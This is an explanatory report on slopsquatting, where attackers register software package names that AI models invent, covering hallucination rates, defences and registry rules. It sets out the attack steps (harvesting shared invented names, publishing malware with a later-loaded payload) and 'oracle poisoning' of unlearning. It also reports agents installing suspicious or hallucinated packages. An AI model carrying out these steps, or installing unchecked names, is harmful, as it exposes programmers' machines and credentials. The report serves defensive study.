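# Third parties that absorb the predictable failures of AI models

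## What a predictable model failure is and who deals with it

A predictable failure of an AI model is an error that recurs often enough across runs, prompts or models for people to anticipate it. The best-studied kind is the invented name. For example, a model recommends a software package that does not exist to one programmer, and others who ask similar questions get the same name. An attacker who learns the name can publish malicious software under it and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. Attackers can do the same with web addresses and code repositories that models invent.

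Third parties provide much of the defence. These are organisations that neither built the model nor chose to use it, but whose systems its output reaches, such as public indexes of software packages, makers of browsers and link filters, and sites that host code. An outside defence is a check or block that one of them runs, outside the model and the application built on it.

### One invented name, step by step

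A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation of what came before. It learned what is likely from a very large body of text, much of it code. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, install software or fetch web pages itself instead of telling the user how.

Programmers usually install some of the code they need as packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from a package registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install` followed by a name downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name. Domain names, such as example.com, work much the same way. Anyone can register an unused one for a small fee, and a browser that follows a link to it loads whatever the holder has put there.

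Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a tool that users start by typing `huggingface-cli`. The tool comes inside a package with a different name, and the correct command to install it is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso Security, noticed that models kept giving a shorter command, `pip install huggingface-cli`. PyPI had no package of that name, so the command produced an error and nothing worse. Lanyado then uploaded an empty package under the name, and from that moment the sequence ran to its end:

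1. A programmer asks a model for the Hugging Face tool, and the model answers with the wrong command.
2. The programmer runs the command, or an agent runs it for the programmer.
3. PyPI sends back the file that stands under the name, having no way to tell which package the programmer meant.
4. The programmer's computer installs the package, and any code inside can run with the programmer's permissions.

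Lanyado's package had no code in it. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, written for the security company Aikido, Durnas explains that a hostile package typically runs a script during installation that collects passwords and access keys from the machine and sends them to the attacker. Some attackers leave the harmful code out of the package and have it downloaded from an outside server during installation, so a simple scan of the package misses it.

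Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported in March 2024 that the empty package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Because automated scanners also download new packages, Lanyado uploaded a control named "blabladsa123", which nobody would ask for, to see how much of the traffic came from machines. DeepLearning.AI's *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and cautions that nobody knows how many of the downloads began with a model. Some people may have followed bad advice on a forum or guessed that the package shared its name with the command, and the control cannot separate those downloads from ones that began with a model.

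The copies that Lanyado found in other people's code are better evidence of how far a wrong name spreads. The README (the page of instructions at the front of a code project) of an Alibaba research project included an instruction to install `huggingface-cli`. A wrong name in a README reaches people who never asked a model anything. Hugging Face had also called the package in one of its projects, and removed the call after Lanyado got in touch.

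Agents can act on a model's mistake without a human reading it first. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, an npm name that a model had apparently made up by combining the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 machine-written instruction files for agents and had spread to 237 code repositories by the time Eriksen claimed it. According to Durnas, the package continued to get a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following those instructions. Agents including Claude and Codex have also installed suspicious code inside company networks, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026).

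An attack adds two steps before Lanyado's four. The attacker first queries one or more models and collects the nonexistent package names they give, then registers malicious packages under those names. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, that uploads are free, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. The only real expense is querying the models, which cost Churilov about $1,160 for five models. The attacker never has to contact the victim or the company behind the model.

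### Why the names sound right

A model recommends packages by continuing text and doesn't look them up unless someone has connected it to a registry. Package names follow conventions, so plausible ones are easy to generate. For example, `express-mongoose` looks like a package because `express` and `mongoose` both are. Durnas describes a colleague who asked a model to connect a Node.js project to OrientDB, a database few people use with Node.js. No obvious package did the job, and the model made some up.

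Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models produce the same wrong name. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it, and the companies train on much the same public text. Models also apply naming patterns where they don't hold. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, and models tell people to install them separately although they ship only inside Ember's main package. Churilov infers that retraining by any one company will not eliminate such a name. That seems right for the ecosystem as a whole, though a company could still remove the name from its own model's answers.

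Models fabricate less often when they can search or check a list of real packages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) argue in *Package Hallucinations* that this access cannot eliminate fabrications, which the field usually calls "hallucinations", because the random sampling that lets a model vary its output also produces them.

### Predictable, random and deliberate

Many model errors are useless to an attacker because they never recur. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) reports that 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never came back. Those 39% are random errors. An attacker can't profit from registering a name that a model won't produce again, so nobody needs to guard it.

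Failures that recur across models matter as much as failures that recur within one. Churilov tested five models from four companies and found 104 names that all five invented. The overlap is larger within a model family. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) passed failed requests to a second model of the same family, and about 84% of the failures recurred.

How often a name must appear in a model's answers to be worth registering depends on what an attacker must spend. Where registration is free, even a name that appears once in a thousand answers may be worth registering.

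Predictable failures differ from deliberate misuse, in which a user asks the model for something harmful, such as working malware, and the developer can train the model to refuse or watch for suspicious accounts. When a model fails predictably, the user has asked an ordinary question and the model gives an ordinary-looking answer. An attacker who exploits the failure doesn't need to tamper with the model, and their queries also look like routine programming questions, so a filter for harmful requests won't catch them.

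Because the errors repeat, attackers can predict them. *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing invented names, describes attackers watching the output of popular models at scale and collecting the names that come up most. A defender can run the same prompts, get much the same list, and block or reserve the names first. Registries may not need the prompts, since their logs of failed requests record the missing names that people try to install.

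Defenders have a harder job than attackers, because they have to cover every invented name while an attacker needs only one good one. But some names are much more common than others. Churilov counted 2,282 distinct invented names, and the 104 shared by all five models account for about 42% of all occurrences. A blocklist of those 104 names would therefore catch a large share of the occurrences, at least for the questions in that sample.

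Attackers seem to have been slow to exploit these names. About 1% of Churilov's names were registered within six months, and at least one of those registrations carried malware. Most of the others are hard to interpret because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had previously hosted malware, and they kept recommending them after the registries removed it. It is not known whether the people who planted that malware had models in mind. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have used invented names to run code of their choosing through popular AI assistants, which goes further than the documented crimes.

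### The word "slopsquatting"

Lanyado wrote about the technique in 2023 and called it "AI package hallucination". The term "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025, when Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, suggested it to Andrew Nesbitt, who created the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms. They were discussing how someone could use a registry's failed requests to find which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker, and Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name. He posted Larson's suggestion on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on.

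The word "slopsquatting" combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspellings of popular packages. Typosquatters rely on typing mistakes, so their package names have to resemble real ones, and npm rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. That rule often doesn't block names that AI models invent. In the study that Gooding summarises, only 13% of the invented names were simple typos of a real package, and nearly half resembled nothing on the registry.

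### Five parties

Five parties influence what happens between the model's answer and the harm. "Developer" here means the company or group that trains and releases a model. People who write software with the model's help are called programmers or users.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's answers in testing and, where it runs the service, in use; seldom what people install afterwards | How it trains the model |
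| Application maker, who builds a coding assistant or agent around a model | The install command before it runs | Whether the program checks the name, asks the user or goes ahead |
| User | One answer, and perhaps a request for approval | Whether to run the command |
| Third party, such as a registry | Requests for a name, and who registered it and when; not the conversation behind the request | Who may register a name, and what its system delivers |
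| Attacker | Any model's answers, and which names are free | What stands under a free name |

One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, trains the Claude models and makes Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them.

The application maker seems the natural party to check packages. The obvious check, whether the package exists, works only until an attacker registers the name, after which the malicious package passes. Spracklen and colleagues call this an illusion of verification. A careful user who looks further may find a convincing README, documentation and a code repository, but an attacker can fake all of these. Durnas recommends looking instead at who published the package and when, which the registry records.

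Asking the user for approval helps less than it might seem to, because a wrong package name can look plausible. Durnas gives the example of an agent that proposes to install `unused-imports`, a malicious package, instead of the real tool, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, though Durnas cannot tell whether those people were following a model, an old web page or another package's requirements.

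When a registry blocks a name, it protects the users of every model at once, including old models that nobody will retrain. But an honest new project also starts with a name that nobody has used before, and the registry can't tell from a request whether a person or a model thought of the name. Some registries have rules that happen to help. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" for their owners, so when Lanyado found models inventing names with such prefixes, no outsider could have registered them. The invented names that matter are those that the registry's rules would let an outsider register.

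This arrangement leaves three questions, and the first is who pays. A registry that screens for invented names spends its own staff time on the errors of someone else's product. The developer's cost share is the fraction of the harm that the developer pays for, and nothing in the chain traced above obliges the developer to pay any of it.

The organizations that could correct a failure may not hear about it. Hugging Face corrected its project because one researcher wrote to the company. When a model directs someone to a malicious package, the model's developer may never find out, and the registry may remove the package without ever learning that a model was recommending it.

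Model developers may do less about errors once others catch them. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the consequences. Lanyado ran the larger study partly to find out whether they had dealt with the problem in the six months since the first study, and found that all four models still invented packages.

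## How often models invent names, and what developers can do about it

In spring 2026, five leading models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, about the same rate as the best commercial models in 2024. Researchers have cut the rate by more than 80% in some small models. But their methods often take extra time or reduce coding ability, and most rely on a registry's list of packages, which an attacker can add to.

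### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming questions and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages, to cover most of what people use packages for.

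Invented package names are hard to count from code alone, because code refers to modules, and a module's name can differ from the name of the package that contains it. For example, a Python program uses `import PIL` to load the image library Pillow. The team therefore collected the install commands that models gave unprompted (about 7% of the output had one) and also asked each model which packages the code needed and which packages the original task would need. They counted a name as invented if it was absent from a January 2024 list of every package on PyPI or npm.

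The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Open models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 21.7%. Lanyado earlier reported more than 20% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four to six times what Spracklen's team found for the same two models. The measured rate therefore probably depends heavily on which questions are asked and how the results are counted.

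Unlucky sampling was not the main cause of the errors. 43% of the invented names that Spracklen's team re-tested came back every time. When the team restricted the models to their likelier continuations, the rate of invented names rose slightly. Both results make sense if the invented name is often the model's most likely answer. Raising the randomness increased the rate, sharply at high settings, but most of the invented names remained when the team lowered it.

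### The same questions in 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of Churilov's paper, from November 2026, replaces three earlier figures that people still quote: a range of 4.62–6.10%, 127 names shared by all five models, and 53 names that an outsider could register.

| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per generation | Refusals |
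|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The per-mention rate is the fraction of package names in a model's answers that are invented, and it is the rate to compare with the 2024 figures. The per-generation rate is the fraction of answers that contain at least one invented name, which is closer to what a user experiences. It is roughly one answer in 47 for the best model and one in 30 for the worst.

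GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other because it responded to 31.5% of the questions with a refusal or no usable code, and an answer without code can't contain a package name. About 3.1% of its usable answers contain an invented name, which puts it in the middle of the group.

Churilov's earlier versions compared names with an old list of packages. For version 4, Churilov looked up each candidate on the live registries, using two methods per registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if every lookup agreed. Because someone might have registered a name between the model's answer in April and the check in November, Churilov also counted a name as invented if its package was created after the answer. These checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because correct import statements such as `PIL` were no longer counted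 as invented names.

The gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading models, with DeepSeek's open model now inventing names at a rate within the commercial range. Otherwise, rates have changed little in two years, though that alone doesn't show how hard developers have tried to lower them. The comparison is also rough, because Churilov took names from import statements and install commands, whereas Spracklen's team relied largely on follow-up questions. A difference of half a point between the two years therefore means little.

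The rate depends partly on who writes the questions. In Churilov's data, models invented 2–3% of the names they gave in response to real Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% in response to questions written by a model. An attacker can choose the kind of question that produces more invented names. All five models invented names more often for Python than for JavaScript, which reverses the 2024 result.

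In 2024, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. Most names in Churilov's data are not shared either. Any two of the five models have on average about 22% of their combined invented names in common. The 104 names that all five models invent matter because they come up so often, and 54 of them differ by one character from an existing package. The registries' rules determine how many of these names an outsider could register.

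The study's measured rates could be too high or too low. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look too low. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Mismatches between module and package names that are too rare for Churilov's list still count as inventions. None of the five models could search, and Churilov notes that looking names up might eliminate the errors.

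### Ordinary tasks, small models and agents

On some tasks, models almost never invent package names. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave each of six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises that use well-known libraries. None of the 1,134 resulting programs imported a package that didn't exist, once the researchers allowed for modules whose names differ from those of their packages.

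They then added 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, many of which named a library for the model to use. Across both sets, between 8% and 18% of each model's programs contained an invented import. All of those came from the added prompts, so the rate on that set alone is about 41%. But importing a made-up library because the user asked for it is a different mistake from inventing the name.

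Churilov's rate of 2–3% of answers lies between these extremes, and so do the questions, which are ordinary but in many cases leave the choice of package to the model. This suggests the danger is greatest when a programmer needs something unusual and doesn't know which package provides it.

Small models that people run on their own computers invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and found that 16% to 48% of the packages they recommended did not exist. In three model families, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller version's. Among stronger models, the larger one does not always do better, since Claude Haiku had a lower rate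 than the larger Claude Sonnet in Churilov's test.

Most measurements cover Python and JavaScript. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends them to Rust. In Djire's tests, the small models did worse in Rust and Ruby than in Python. Djire and colleagues found that some earlier counts were too high because they included modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, as missing packages. In their own data, this mistake would have raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. It did not affect Churilov's figures, which contained no such modules.

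There is less evidence about agents. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) includes a test of three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, working from an ordinary instruction file. Their rate of installing invented packages stayed below 3.5% in every setting. That is only an upper limit, so the true rate might be near zero or about the same as for a model that only answers questions.

### Why models guess

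Models can often recognise package names they have invented. Spracklen's team showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three were right about their own inventions more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called nearly every name valid.

A model may recommend a package that it would reject if asked directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a possible explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that errors first arise because a model cannot always distinguish true statements from false ones that look just like them. An invented package name, for example, can follow the same conventions as a real one.

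On this account, the errors survive further training because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so a developer who trains for high scores ends up with a model that guesses. Coding tests have the same flaw, because a program that imports a nonexistent package scores no worse than a blank answer.

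Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks score answers, and doubt that adding more tests for made-up facts would help. If a model lost a point for each wrong answer, for instance, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. One developer can't make this change alone, because its competitors' models would still gain points by guessing on the benchmarks that dominate the public rankings.

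A model that declines more questions is less useful, and it may decline the wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini refused far more than the other models in Churilov's test and still had the highest rate of invented names per mention. The low reasoning setting may account for some of that.

### Looking names up first

The most direct fix is to give the model a list of real packages before it answers. An agent can do the same by searching for a package that does what it needs and fetching one of the results, instead of writing a name from memory. The closest evidence comes from experiments with retrieval, in which a program finds relevant entries in a database and adds them to the prompt.

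Spracklen's team built such a database from the 20,000 most popular Python packages. For each question, the program retrieved the five most relevant statements about what a package can do. The team also tried asking the model to check the package names it gave, up to five times, and training it further on answers without invented names. The table shows the share of invented names under each method.

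| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Further training | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retrieval halved the rate at which CodeLlama invented names but helped DeepSeek much less. Self-checking barely changed CodeLlama's rate, as expected, because the model classifies nearly every name as valid.

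In the newer tests by Djire and colleagues, retrieval lowered the average rate of invented names over eight models and four languages from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest improvement of the seven defences they tried. But it raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 points on average, and one small model's rate rose from 34% to 61%. The researchers suspect the npm database or the way they searched it caused the increase. An application maker who added retrieval and tested it only in Python would have missed the increase.

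A short list of popular packages keeps out an attacker's new package, but it also leaves out obscure packages that a user with an unusual task may need. Models seem to invent package names most often on such tasks.

Djire's team also tested methods that change how a model picks its next word and need no database. The simplest, taking the most likely word every time, lowered the average rate to 25.6% and gave the most useful recommendations of the methods scored for usefulness. The team scored usefulness because a defence can reduce invented names simply by making the model recommend fewer packages. They measured it by how far each answer overlapped with a set of real packages suited to the task. More elaborate methods sometimes did harm. One that brings in a second model when the first is uncertain left 29% of one model's Rust programs with syntax errors.

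All of these defences weakened when the prompt contained a fictitious name. Djire and colleagues told the models to install and use packages that did not exist, and the rate for Mistral 7B, the best of the eight on ordinary prompts, rose by 48 points on average. Retrieval and self-checking remained the most effective defences, but even with them most models accepted a large share of the false names. An agent could likewise accept a wrong package name that it reads in a README or an instruction file.

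### Checking names before installation

An application maker can also let the model answer freely and check the names afterwards. Raj and Sahu built a coding agent that does this for models running on a user's own machine:

1. The program extracts package names from the import statements and install commands in the model's code.
2. It matches import names to package names and examines the registry's information about each package.
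3. If a name looks invented, the program asks the model again, with more randomness each time.
4. If the retries run out, it passes the request to a second model and starts over.

Raising the randomness makes some sense, because an invented name is often the model's most likely answer and asking again in the same way will often produce it again. However, more randomness also produces more invented names overall. In the 2024 tests, the GPT models' rates climbed steeply once the setting passed 1.0, and Raj and Sahu's last retry uses 1.2. Passing the request to a second model doesn't always help either, because even models from different companies invent some of the same names. The program also ignores install commands outside code blocks, even though a user might copy them.

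*PackMonitor* checks package names as the model writes them. Its full title includes the phrase "zero package hallucinations", but even a perfect check of this kind would guarantee only that each name is on a list.

Hillah and colleagues deal with names that someone has already registered by giving each name a probability of being bad instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A package that exists but is less than 180 days old and lists no author starts at 30%, a figure the researchers chose by judgement and would adjust as people reviewed the flagged packages. A company could then block everything above 90% and have a person look at anything above 20%.

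In testing, the extra rule flagged ten programs that had passed a plain registry check. All ten were flagged because of two new packages, both of which may be legitimate. The main drawback of such rules is that every legitimate new project looks suspicious for its first few months. Checks after the fact also need access to the registry and delay every answer, and each retry can produce another invented name.

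### Retraining the model

Changing the model itself avoids those delays and protects users whose software checks nothing. Further training gave the lowest rates of invented names of any single method in 2024, but it roughly halved the share of problems DeepSeek Coder solved on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, looked for a way to avoid that loss. Their method, adaptive unlearning, works in a loop:

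1. The model answers coding questions, and a program looks up every package it names in a copy of PyPI's list.
2. The program sorts the pieces of each answer into real package names, invented names and everything else.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and it keeps everything else close to the original model.
4. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

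Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

The penalty for an invented name depends on how likely the new model is to write it compared with the original:

$$L_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. As $p_{\text{new}}$ falls, the penalty shrinks towards zero, so training stops lowering a name's probability once the name has become unlikely. The term for the rest of the text proved essential, because the model's coding ability deteriorated severely in an early version without it.

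The method lowered the rate from 21.2% to 2.6% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. In one example, two invented names were likely answers to a question about web frameworks at the start of training. By the end, both were very unlikely, and the probability of the real package `uvicorn` had risen from near zero to nearly 100%.

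These results are promising but narrower than they look. The researchers trained on 20 questions, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same questions. The test therefore shows that the fix still works when the questions are reworded, but it is much weaker evidence that the fix works on tasks the model never trained on. The researchers also lacked the computing power to try the method on a leading model, though a large developer would have enough.

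Model editing is a narrower technique that changes particular associations in a trained model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) applies it to package names. *LLM Ghostbusters* objects that editing techniques are designed to replace one fact with another, whereas package invention is a general tendency that can produce an open-ended set of names.

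### When the attacker registers first

Nearly all of these fixes treat a package as real if its name is in the registry. An attacker can put an invented name there for free by registering it.

The malicious package therefore passes a check at installation. The effect on adaptive unlearning is worse. Once the attacker has registered an invented name, the program in step 2 sorts it with the real packages, and the training makes the model recommend it more often. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this "oracle poisoning" and points out that nothing in the loop would reveal it. The developer would see the rate of invented names fall while the model learned to recommend malware.

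Few invented names have gained an owner so far. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data did so within six months. But an attacker would choose names deliberately, and would need only one that many models repeat.

The *LLM Ghostbusters* team recommends training only on a copy of the registry that has been audited for such packages. Dates can help with the audit. According to Djire and colleagues, *Importing Phantoms* (2025), an early study of invented names, proposed checking packages against registry records that take time into account. Churilov's method suggests a rule. If a model wrote a name before anyone had registered it, the model cannot have learned it from that package, and the later registration deserves suspicion. Developers who run their own models as a service are well placed to apply this rule, since they could log when their models first wrote each name. The rule would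 also flag some honest projects that happened to pick the same name, so a person would need to review the matches.

### What one developer's fix leaves in place

If Google had eliminated every invented name from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in Churilov's test, the total number of occurrences across the five models would have fallen by about a quarter. All 104 shared names would have remained, because each of the other four models still produces them. An attacker who had registered one of those names could still have reached users of the other four models.

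The fix would still help Google's own users, and it would remove the names that only Gemini invents.

Improvements to open models are harder to distribute. A developer can switch all users of a model it runs as a service to a new version, but it can't replace the copies of an open model that people have downloaded or the versions that others have built from them. For example, anyone could publish corrected versions of the DeepSeek models in the unlearning experiment, but people who already have the originals would need to learn of the correction and choose to install it.

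Even if models rarely invented package names, attackers would have some to exploit. Spracklen and colleagues estimate that at tens of millions of code completions a day, a rate of a fraction of one percent would still produce tens of thousands of invented package names daily.

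## How package registries block invented names

PyPI and npm aimed most of their defences at misspelled names and malware, but those defences also block many names that AI models invent. Anyone can still register others, including 41 Python names and 12 npm names on an early list that Churilov compiled.

Registries can act when someone claims a name or after someone publishes a package. Package managers, the programs that fetch and install packages, can act at installation.

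| Tool | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited names | Someone tries to register a name on the administrators' list | Registration fails |
| Normalisation and similarity rules | A new name looks too much like an existing one | Registration fails |
| Reserved namespaces | An outsider uses a prefix that belongs to an organisation | Registration fails |
| Review of uploads | Someone publishes a package or a new version | A program or a person inspects the code |
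| Malware reports | A user or security company reports a package | Administrators inspect it and may remove it |
| Quarantine | Administrators suspect a package | Nobody can install it until they decide |
| Placeholders | npm removes malware | An empty package occupies the name |
| Minimum package age | A version is younger than the user's limit | The package manager won't install it |

### Refusing a name at registration

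PyPI's help page, which a participant in the forum thread on *PEP 752* quotes, gives four reasons for refusing a new name:

1. The name matches a module in Python's standard library.
2. The name is too similar to that of an existing project.
3. Another user has registered the name without releasing anything.
4. The administrators have prohibited the name.

The most direct way for a registry to block an invented name is to prohibit anyone from registering it. PyPI, for example, prohibits `requirements.txt` because people often type `pip install requirements.txt` when they want to install the packages listed in a file of that name. The command therefore fails, and no attacker can upload a package under that name.

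But an administrator has to learn of a name before prohibiting it, and outsiders can't tell a prohibited name from a free one. In the thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a contributor explains that a proposed lookup tool has stalled. Churilov had to ask PyPI's security team how many invented names an outsider could claim, and the team replied with a number but no names.

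Normalisation works without a list. Before comparing names, PyPI removes easily overlooked differences, such as capitals, hyphens and dots, and treats some similar-looking characters, such as the letter o and zero, as the same. This sometimes blocks honest authors. In *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, the owner of `nomad-tools` reports that PyPI refused the name `nomadtools` when they wanted to rename the project. Another author, in *PyPI*, could not register `multisearch` and asked which project it resembled, because the error message didn't include its name.

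These rules still miss many misspellings, because stripping hyphens doesn't catch an extra or missing letter. In *Typo squatting on PyPI*, participants found packages named `nuumpy`, `jupter` and `panadas`, each one letter away from the name of a very popular package.

### Why similarity rules miss new names

A similarity rule blocks a new name only if it is close to an existing package's name, and many invented names aren't. For example, `react-codeshift` differs by several letters from both of the real names it combines, and npm accepted it when Eriksen claimed it on 14 January 2026.

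By then the name had been available to register for three months. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to files dated 17 October 2025 that contained instructions for agents to run the package with `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. Most of the 237 repositories that contained the name were copies of the first one. One person had copied the files into more than 30 repositories, and someone else had translated them into Japanese.

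Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five days. A newly claimed name usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and then none, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents. That is plausible, but five days of single-digit counts aren't enough to identify who or what downloaded the package.

Eriksen also looked for unpublished npm names that appear in documentation and scripts. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* reports that npm refused a few of these names, such as `rsbuild` and `vuedoc`, for being too similar to existing packages, but Aikido claimed 128 others. These had 121,539 downloads in seven months, 79% of them for three names. The claimed names are mostly people's shorthand rather than inventions of models. For example, the real package behind `cucumber-js` is `@cucumber/cucumber`. But models make the same kind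 of mistake, and have given `huggingface-cli` as a package name.

A rule that blocked every name within one letter of an existing one would catch more. It would have blocked 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names, and those 54 account for 58% of the times the models produced a shared name.

Such a rule would also refuse many honest authors, because the registries already hold so many names, about 857,000 on PyPI and about 4.2 million on npm. When Churilov allowed a difference of two letters, 81 of the 104 names matched a registered name, which reflects how crowded the registries are more than anything about the names themselves. Comparing new names only with popular packages would cause fewer false alarms and still catch `nuumpy`, but it would miss an invented name that resembles an obscure package.

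### Reserved namespaces

npm has a stronger protection for some names. A name such as `@ember/service` has a scope, the part before the slash, and only the scope's owner can publish under it. Four of the 16 npm names that all five models invent are in the `@ember` scope, and they account for 148 of the 209 times the models gave one of the 16. An attacker can't use any of these four, however often models recommend them.

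PyPI has no scopes, but *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024) proposes letting organisations reserve name prefixes. (A PEP is a formal proposal for changing Python or its infrastructure.) A co-author of the proposal says in its discussion thread that Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs, publishes more than 90 packages whose names begin with `apache-airflow-providers-` and adds another every few months. A model that has seen these names can easily invent another that fits the pattern. If Airflow had reserved the prefix, nobody else could register the invented name.

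*PEP 752* was still a draft in June 2026. One objection raised in its discussion is that it would rank corporations above volunteers and create more work for PyPI's administrators. It would also leave names without a reserved prefix unprotected, such as `huggingface-cli`.

### Catching a package after publication

Because neither registry reviews first uploads, the remaining tools work only after people can install the package. Automatic scanners search new packages for malicious code, but an attacker can publish an empty package under an invented name and add the malware later. Watching for suspicious names produces too many alerts. PyPI once tried automatic alerts for new packages with names close to existing ones, but dropped them because administrators couldn't use the alerts even as a starting point for investigations.

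Users can report a package as malware, but a suspicious name is not enough to get it removed. When forum users reported `nuumpy` and similar packages, a PyPI administrator replied in *Typo squatting on PyPI* that they weren't malware and asked people to stop. The administrator leaves such projects alone until there is a clear sign of abuse, and doesn't judge them by what they might become. Some participants objected that the owner could add malware at any time, and the administrator answered that this is true of every package on PyPI.

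In the summer of 2025, PyPI acted against a bulk upload of empty packages. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations*, someone created more than 250 accounts in June, most in two bursts of a few hours. Between 26 June and 11 July, the accounts published 1,525 projects with no code, 740 of them on 30 June. PyPI's administrators first heard about it on 8 July, from a user whose model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended one of the projects. By then, 1,497 of the projects were online, and the first had been there for 12 days.

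PyPI removed the projects, disabled the accounts and banned new registrations from the email provider they used. It suggests that many of the names may have been commands that popular packages install, which can differ from the package's own name. Mistaking a command for a package name is the same error as with `huggingface-cli`, and it would explain why a model recommended one of the names. But PyPI reports only one such recommendation, and the names could equally have been meant for people who make the same mistake. PyPI also considered that the campaign might have been a rehearsal for a later attack.

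Quarantine is a milder step than removal. PyPI stops offering a suspected project's files but keeps them, so administrators can examine them and restore the project if the suspicion was wrong. *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* lists PEP 792 as final since July 2025. The PEP lets a registry publish a status for each project, including "quarantined". Quarantine limits harm during an investigation, but someone has to notice the package first.

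When npm removes malware, it often puts an empty placeholder under the name so that nobody can register it again. At least 23 of the names that models suggested to Churilov had once hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, where all of them have placeholders, and ten were on PyPI. Durnas notes that `unused-imports` now has a placeholder too.

Placeholders protect only names that an attacker has already used, and those are a small minority of invented names. In the 2024 measurements that Socket summarises, 0.17% of the invented Python names matched packages deleted from PyPI between 2020 and 2022.

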